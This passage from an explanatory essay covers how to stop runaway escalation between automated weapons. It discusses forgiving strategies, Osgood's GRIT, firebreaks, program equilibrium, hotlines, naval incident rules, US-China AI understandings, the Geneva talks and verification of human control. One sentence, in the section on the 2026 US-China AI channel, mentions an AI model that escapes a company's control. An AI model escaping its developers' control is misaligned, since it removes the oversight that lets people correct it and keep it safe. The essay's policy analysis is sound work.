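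The side that made the mistake can also stop the retaliation by accepting one reply without answering it. Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod found in 1995 that this "contrite" strategy restored cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation. It would have suited Payne's tournament, where a side knew when its own move had been an accident. It cannot correct a false alarm, because a side that attacks on a false alarm believes it is answering a real attack.

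### Replies smaller than the provocation

An army would find it hard to explain why it ignored one attack in three at random, but it could answer every attack with less harm than it suffered. Its replies have to be small enough to allow for error. If A's sensors might overstate harm by 50%, and B might answer each attack with 1.2 times the harm it suffered, A has to reply with less than 1/(1.5 × 1.2), or about 56%, of the harm it believes it has suffered to make sure the exchange shrinks.

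An aggressor could decide that an attack is worth the harm from such a reply. If B seizes a village that it values at 10, and A responds with harm worth 5, B is still better off and may seize another. A may not have to hit harder to prevent this. It can retake the village, which removes B's gain, and keep its punishment small. Small replies are therefore safest for a side that can defend or recover what it might lose.

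### Osgood's small steps down

Rules that make each reply smaller than the last attack stop a conflict from growing, but they do not ease the tension between two hostile sides. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for easing it, called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT).

One side announces a small conciliatory step, explains that it is part of a wider effort, and invites the other side to respond however it chooses. The first side then takes the step on schedule, even if the other side has promised nothing. If the other side reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If it attacks, the first side resists firmly but only enough to restore the earlier position. No step should weaken the first side's ability to defend itself.

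The usual example is from 1963, when President Kennedy announced on 10 June that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Soviet Union published his speech, the two governments agreed on a direct communications link ten days later, and in August they signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this the "Kennedy experiment" and thought it supported the method. But both leaders had just been through the Cuban missile crisis, and their governments had discussed a test ban for years, so they might have reached agreement anyway.

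Osgood's method limits what an exploiter can gain. If A cuts its remaining border patrols by 10% at each step and stops after two unanswered steps, it has given up 19% of them. Announcing each step also helps if B's sensors are poor, because B knows what to look for and when. B must still notice the cuts, and RAND's researchers expected machines to be worse than people at reading signs of de-escalation. An automated force would need either a way for announcements to reach a person or a rule that reduces its own activity when the other side's falls.

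### Firebreaks

When a rule limits the amount of force, people can argue about how much is too much. A firebreak avoids that argument by drawing the line between kinds of force. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling observed that a rule of "no gas" is simple, whereas a rule allowing some gas raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances. In the Second World War, the main powers in Europe had large stocks of poison gas but largely refrained from using it against each other in battle, even as they bombed cities.

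The line between nuclear and conventional weapons is the most important firebreak today. The draft Senate bill would protect it by forbidding AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not cover the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid that.

Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest another possible firebreak, between destroying machines and killing people. Each side could order its automated forces to attack only unmanned vehicles. An opponent might exploit this by putting one soldier in each vehicle it wants to protect, though that would defeat one of the main purposes of automating. A bigger problem is that crewed and unmanned aircraft can look alike on radar. Missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead pose a similar problem, because the target may not know which is coming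 until it lands.

A firebreak also doesn't stop a conflict from growing before it reaches the line. Two forces that never kill a soldier could still destroy thousands of machines, and each would have more reason to cross the line as its losses mounted. Once one side has crossed, there may be no equally clear place to stop.

### What one side can adopt alone

Most controls can leave a side worse off, depending on what its opponent does, but expiry dates carry the least risk of this. If a drone's battery lasts 40 minutes, a software limit of 60 minutes doesn't shorten its flight, and it protects against a fault that keeps the drone attacking after someone recharges it. Expiry can even help the side that adopts it by reducing the danger to its own troops. Some American commanders in the Gulf War were reluctant to use mines because they feared the mines would slow or kill their own troops.

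A state also loses nothing by keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons if its forces would survive a surprise attack and its leaders, or their successors, could still give the order. A state that fears losing both in the first strike, the fear that Perimeter addressed, would give something up by keeping AI out.

A side loses little by limiting its attacks if it can still intercept freely, but its commander needs time to lift the limits. In the earlier example of a real attack across a border, a ten-minute delay meant 16 hits instead of eight. A side that takes Osgood's steps gives up little and can decide in advance how much.

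Forgiving some attacks leaves a side worse off against an aggressor, but it may still be worthwhile even if the other side does not forgive. Suppose A does not know whether B is a strict tit-for-tat player or will attack in every round, and both sides have the 5% rate of false alarms. Against an aggressor, A averages 0.67 a round if it forgives a third of attacks and 1 if it forgives none. Against a strict tit-for-tat player, A averages 2.68 with forgiveness, but without it the average eventually falls to 1 because false alarms lead to permanent fighting. With these payoffs, A does better to forgive unless it thinks B is more than about 83% likely to be an aggressor. The calculation assumes that A can survive an unanswered attack, so it applies better to clashes between patrols than to missile strikes on a capital.

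## How opponents can stop together

One side can end a runaway by restraining only its own machines if the opponent's are merely reacting to them. If the two governments are also fighting over something, both have to stop, and each may fear that the other will use the pause to bring up troops, recharge its drones or strike.

This is a commitment problem. Both sides would gain from keeping a promise, but neither can convince the other that it will. In the bargaining account of war, this is one reason fighting can continue even when each side knows the other's strength.

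Suppose two governments each decide whether to stop. Compared with the war going on, the payoffs (A's first) are:

| | B stops | B keeps fighting |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 5, 5 | −6, 3 |
| **A keeps fighting** | 3, −6 | 0, 0 |

Neither side wants to cheat here, since a truce is worth 5 and attacking an opponent that has stopped is worth only 3. But if A thinks B will stop with probability p, stopping is better for A only when

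5p − 6(1 − p) > 3p, which means p > 75%.

Two governments that would both keep a truce may therefore go on fighting because each is only 70% sure of the other. Good defences help more than promises. If A lost 1 instead of 6 when the other side broke the truce, it would need to be only 33% sure. But if a surprise attack were worth 8 instead of 3, each side would do better to cheat even if it trusted the other completely.

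A truce can also fail because one side builds weapons faster during it. Suppose A and B each have 1,000 drones, and A builds 50 a month while B builds 150. After six months of peace, A has 1,300 and B has 1,900. B may sincerely promise not to use that lead, but nothing forces it to keep the promise once it is ahead, so A may prefer to fight now. The two could agree to limit production, and inspectors could at least visit factories to check compliance.

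### Why promises about software are hard to believe

An armoured brigade that has withdrawn 100 kilometres needs hours to return, and satellites may detect it on the way. But if a drone fleet stops because someone has switched off its attack function, one encrypted message can switch that function back on. The opponent gets almost no warning, so a promise to keep the function off gives it very little protection.

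Inspection is difficult too. A government can show inspectors one program and run another, or restore the old version after they leave. If the software includes a neural network, inspectors could read every number in it and still not know what the drones would do in an untested situation. Even a government that intends to keep its word has a good reason to refuse inspection, because an opponent that studies the program may learn how to fool it.

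But software has one advantage over a general's intentions because another party can copy and run it. Game theorists have used this to design promises that depend on the other side's program.

### Programs that read each other

In the tit-for-tat example, mutual peace is worth 3 to each side, mutual attack is worth 1 to each, and attacking a restrained opponent is worth 5 to the attacker. In a single round, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed the case where each side hands its decision to a program that can read the other side's program first.

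A could submit a program that holds fire if B's program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. B then gets 3 by submitting the same program and at most 1 by submitting anything else, so peace becomes stable even in a single round. However, a stray space in one copy would make both programs attack.

*Robust Program Equilibrium* (Caspar Oesterheld, 2019) proposes a sturdier rule that doesn't require the two programs to match. With a small probability, say 5%, the program holds fire immediately. Otherwise it simulates how the other side's program would respond to it and copies that response. If both sides use this rule, each simulation may start another, but after about 19 on average, one holds fire immediately. Every program in the chain copies that choice, so both sides hold fire. An opponent that always attacks gets 5 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, compared with the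 3 it would get from peace.

With a mediator, neither side has to show the other its code. Each side can hand its decision to a trusted third party. If both do, the mediator holds fire for both, and if only one does, the mediator attacks on that side's behalf. With the same payoffs, a side never does worse by using the mediator than by attacking. But governments are unlikely to let an outsider control their weapons. More modestly, a neutral party could hold a signed stop order from each side and release both or neither. Neither side would then have to stop first, though either could start again.

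### Making the clash less harmful

Opponents who cannot agree on who should give way may still agree to fight less destructively. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer study parties that leave decisions to representatives, such as software. A safe Pareto improvement changes the representatives' instructions so that every party is at least as well off as before, however the representatives would have acted, so the parties don't need to predict who would have won.

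Suppose two automated forces meet in a disputed strip of land, and each either presses forward or gives way. If only one presses, it gains 4 and the other gets 0. If both give way, each gets 2. If both press, they fight and each loses 10. Now suppose the two governments agree that when both forces press, the forces will jam each other for an hour instead of shooting, so that each side loses only 1. As long as the forces press exactly when they would have before, this agreement can't hurt either government, and each loses 9 less whenever the forces clash.

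The condition matters because software that knew about the milder penalty would have more reason to press. At the old penalty, the balanced strategy is to press one time in six. At the new one it is two times in three:

| | How often each side presses | Average payoff per side |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting | 1 in 6 | 1.67 |
| Jamming, same decisions as before | 1 in 6 | 1.92 |
| Jamming, software adapts to it | 2 in 3 | 0.67 |

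In the last row, both governments are worse off than if they had kept shooting. To avoid this, Oesterheld and Conitzer have the representatives choose as if the original game still applied, so the software here would still treat a clash as a loss of 10. Each government must then be able to check that the other's software does this. A government that expects a milder clash might also order its force to be more aggressive from the start.

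These tools remain largely theoretical. The proofs supporting them assume that each side knows which program the other is really running, and rival armies have no accepted way to show this to each other.

### The hotline of 1963

Older agreements help opponents explain themselves without either having to reveal how its weapons work. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev went through ordinary diplomatic channels and sometimes took many hours. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) recounts that the United States proposed a direct link that December, the two governments signed an agreement the following June, and the link opened on 30 August 1963.

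The hotline was originally a pair of teletype machines, not the red telephone of popular films. Written messages are slower than speech, but they leave less room for mistranslation and give a leader time to think. Satellite links, fax and email later replaced the original equipment. A separate agreement in 1971 listed some occasions for using the hotline, such as giving notice of a missile launch that the other side might misunderstand.

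Only heads of government use the hotline. Routine messages go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which have exchanged the notifications required by arms control agreements since 1988, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. Their staffs work around the clock, so one side can send a warning at any hour without first reaching the other side's president.

### Whether anyone answers

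Moscow and Washington did answer each other's hotline messages, but the messages were not always calming. They exchanged 20 during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. President Johnson used the hotline to assure the Soviets that he too wanted a ceasefire. On 10 June the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action unless Israel stopped fighting within hours, and Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Neither leader had used the hotline in the tense weeks before the war, when doing so might have helped prevent the fighting.

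Miller gives other examples of leaders using the hotline to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger wrote that he helped draft a message to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow during the India-Pakistan war of 1971, and Jimmy Carter said he used the hotline to send his toughest message as president after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Speed can also do harm. In 1967 the leaders exchanged messages so quickly that they failed to take account of an important meeting between their own diplomats.

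China has a poorer record of answering. It has had a leaders' hotline with the United States since 1998 and a military one since 2008, but it did not answer in several crises. Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, said in 2021 that American calls had rung for hours in an empty room. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. More hotlines would not help if a government is ignoring calls deliberately, or if nobody on duty has permission to speak before the leadership has decided what to say.

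Communication lines that officers use regularly seem to work better. In February 2018, several hundred pro-government fighters, many of them Russian mercenaries, attacked American forces in eastern Syria. The Americans spoke to Russian officers over an existing military line before and during the battle, and Russia's regular forces stayed out of it.

In May 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other with drones and missiles for four days. According to India's foreign ministry, at 12:37 p.m. on 10 May Pakistan asked for a call between the two directors of military operations, but technical trouble with the hotline delayed the call until 3:35 p.m. The two officers agreed to stop fighting from 5 p.m. Each side accused the other of violations that night, but the ceasefire largely held. American pressure probably helped too, though India denies that anyone mediated.

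The ceasefire came 4 hours and 23 minutes after the request. That was fast enough for a war in which people ordered the strikes. In the earlier example of runaway escalation, people had three days to intervene when replies came an hour apart, but only 72 minutes when they came a minute apart. A hotline would be too slow in the second case unless an automatic pause had already stopped the machines.

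These cases are too few to yield a rate at which governments answer. Refusals make news, and many successful calls probably stay secret.

### Rules for close encounters

An agreement on how forces behave near each other can prevent some of the incidents that governments would otherwise have to explain over a hotline. In the 1960s, Soviet and American warships regularly harassed each other at close range. In May 1967, the destroyer USS Walker collided with two Soviet warships in two days. The two navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement, and their governments signed it in Moscow in May 1972.

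The agreement sets no limits on the number of ships or where they may sail. Ships that watch the other side's vessels must stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Neither ships nor aircraft may simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Ships use agreed signals to show their intentions, and each government announces dangerous exercises several days in advance. Complaints go through naval attachés, and the two navies meet every year to discuss incidents. According to Miller, the purpose is to let the navies sort out a mishap before it becomes a crisis.

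By a commonly cited estimate, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year soon afterwards. Relations between the superpowers were improving at the same time, so the agreement may not account for the whole drop. It also couldn't prevent deliberate collisions. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to push them out of waters the Soviet Union claimed.

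In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems, especially in the air and at sea. It would set rules for how these systems behave around each other and reduce doubt about whether a person intended what a machine did. They hoped states would have their own reasons to follow the rules, as drivers have for keeping to the same side of the road. They also suggested that states could mark systems to show how autonomous they are, or keep them out of certain areas.

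A distance rule shows how such an agreement could work. If two drones fly towards each other at 100 kilometres an hour each, they close a gap of 500 metres in 9 seconds and a gap of 20 kilometres in 6 minutes. Keeping swarms 20 kilometres apart would give people some time to intervene, at least if the drones are slow. Each side could use its own radar to check compliance, without seeing the other's code. Software can also follow a distance rule more consistently than a captain who wants to show courage.

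Signals would be harder, because a government could falsely mark a deliberate attack as "autonomous" and blame it on a malfunction. Governments would gain less from this excuse if the agreement made them as responsible for their machines' actions as for their officers'.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no way to check compliance.

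The two governments added a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' wording, which nearly matches, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The governments also set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

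The AI channel may have little to do with weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly when something goes seriously wrong with one of its own AI models, which could mean a model that has escaped a company's control, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 17 November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The military memorandum would be more useful in a clash between drones, but *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) notes that China's one-page statement gave few details. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Wu that the working-level mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability outlast the leaders' personal relationship.

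Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention military use. Neither account quotes an agreed text, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

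Even in Bessent's version, the wording would not rule out a flash war. A runaway exchange could begin with a minor incident and grow through replies that no one would call a major operation. The understanding covers launching an operation, which may not include the strikes that follow. And "involved" could describe an officer who approves a thousand targets a day. Still, Bessent's account puts conventional war on the agenda, which the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons did not. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put the understanding in writing.

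| Date | What the two governments undertook | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Any way to check |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents, and a memorandum on military crises | What counts as an incident, and who answers |
| November 2026 | A human involved in major military operations, by Bessent's account | An agreed text, and the meaning of "major" and "involved" |

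Other nuclear-armed states have made similar promises about nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan as having said "in some form" that humans will stay in control of their use. The two nuclear-armed states not on the list are North Korea and Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. The pledges may require little change, since even the Soviet Perimeter system, which by most accounts left the final decision to a person, could satisfy one.

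### The Geneva talks

A wider group of states has discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The 128 member states told a group of experts to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, according to the legal news service Jurist. The states will decide later whether it should be binding.

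The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. It had argued in an earlier paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

Most governments taking part replied that the laws of war were not written for machines that make targeting decisions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

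*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft was weakened during the last night of talks. Early in the week, a majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft no longer promised a treaty, though it still said "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both terms, and by 3:30 they were gone. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had not authorized negotiations of any kind.

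Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". Løvold, who supports a treaty, thinks the result gives Russia and the United States a veto over any binding rules. Both judgements are reasonable. The experts now have a task and a deadline, but the states that opposed a treaty can still refuse one in 2028.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as campaigners against landmines did in the 1990s. The resulting 1997 treaty banned antipersonnel mines outright, whereas the convention's own protocol only restricted them. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the ban, and in 2025 five European states began to withdraw because they feared Russia. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore protect many civilians but fail to bind the armies most likely to fight an automated war. It could also lose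 members that fear a neighbour that hasn't joined.

### What inspectors could check

A promise to keep a human in control is unusually hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but a drone looks the same whether a person or a program chose its target. Inspectors could see officers at every screen in a control room and still not know whether an attack required the officers' approval.

Timing can sometimes show that a force is answering attacks without human approval. If every reply comes within half a second, nobody had time to approve it. But a slow reply doesn't show that a person approved it, because a programmer can easily add a delay.

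In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that armies store a record of what the operator saw and ordered in each attack. An army would keep the record secret but give an international body its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. If investigators later asked to see the record, they could compute the hash again to check that it hadn't been changed, because even a small change would produce a different code.

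Random checks could then reveal a pattern of attacks that no human ordered. If one attack in ten were of this kind, opening 30 records at random would give a 96% chance of finding at least one. This works only if false records look different from true ones. The hash shows that nobody changed the file afterwards, but an army could have invented the operator's order before the file was hashed. Requiring each operator to sign every order with a personal device would make this harder, though an army could still have a machine operate the devices or tell its operators to sign everything.

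Hardware is easier to inspect than human judgement. States could agree that every armed drone must carry a receiver for a stop order and a battery that limits its flight. Inspectors could check samples at factories, and each side could examine drones that crashed on its territory. Ukrainian investigators learned from wreckage that the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas. A drone needs a receiver to get a stop order, but having one doesn't prove that anyone will send the order.

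The easiest thing to verify is whether an attack has stopped. If two governments agree to keep armed drones on their own side of a border for half an hour, radar can show whether they have done so, whether people or software control the drones. A cyber truce would be harder to check because an intruder may stay inside a network for months without doing anything visible. Half an hour without visible activity could mean that the attack is over or that the next one is ready.
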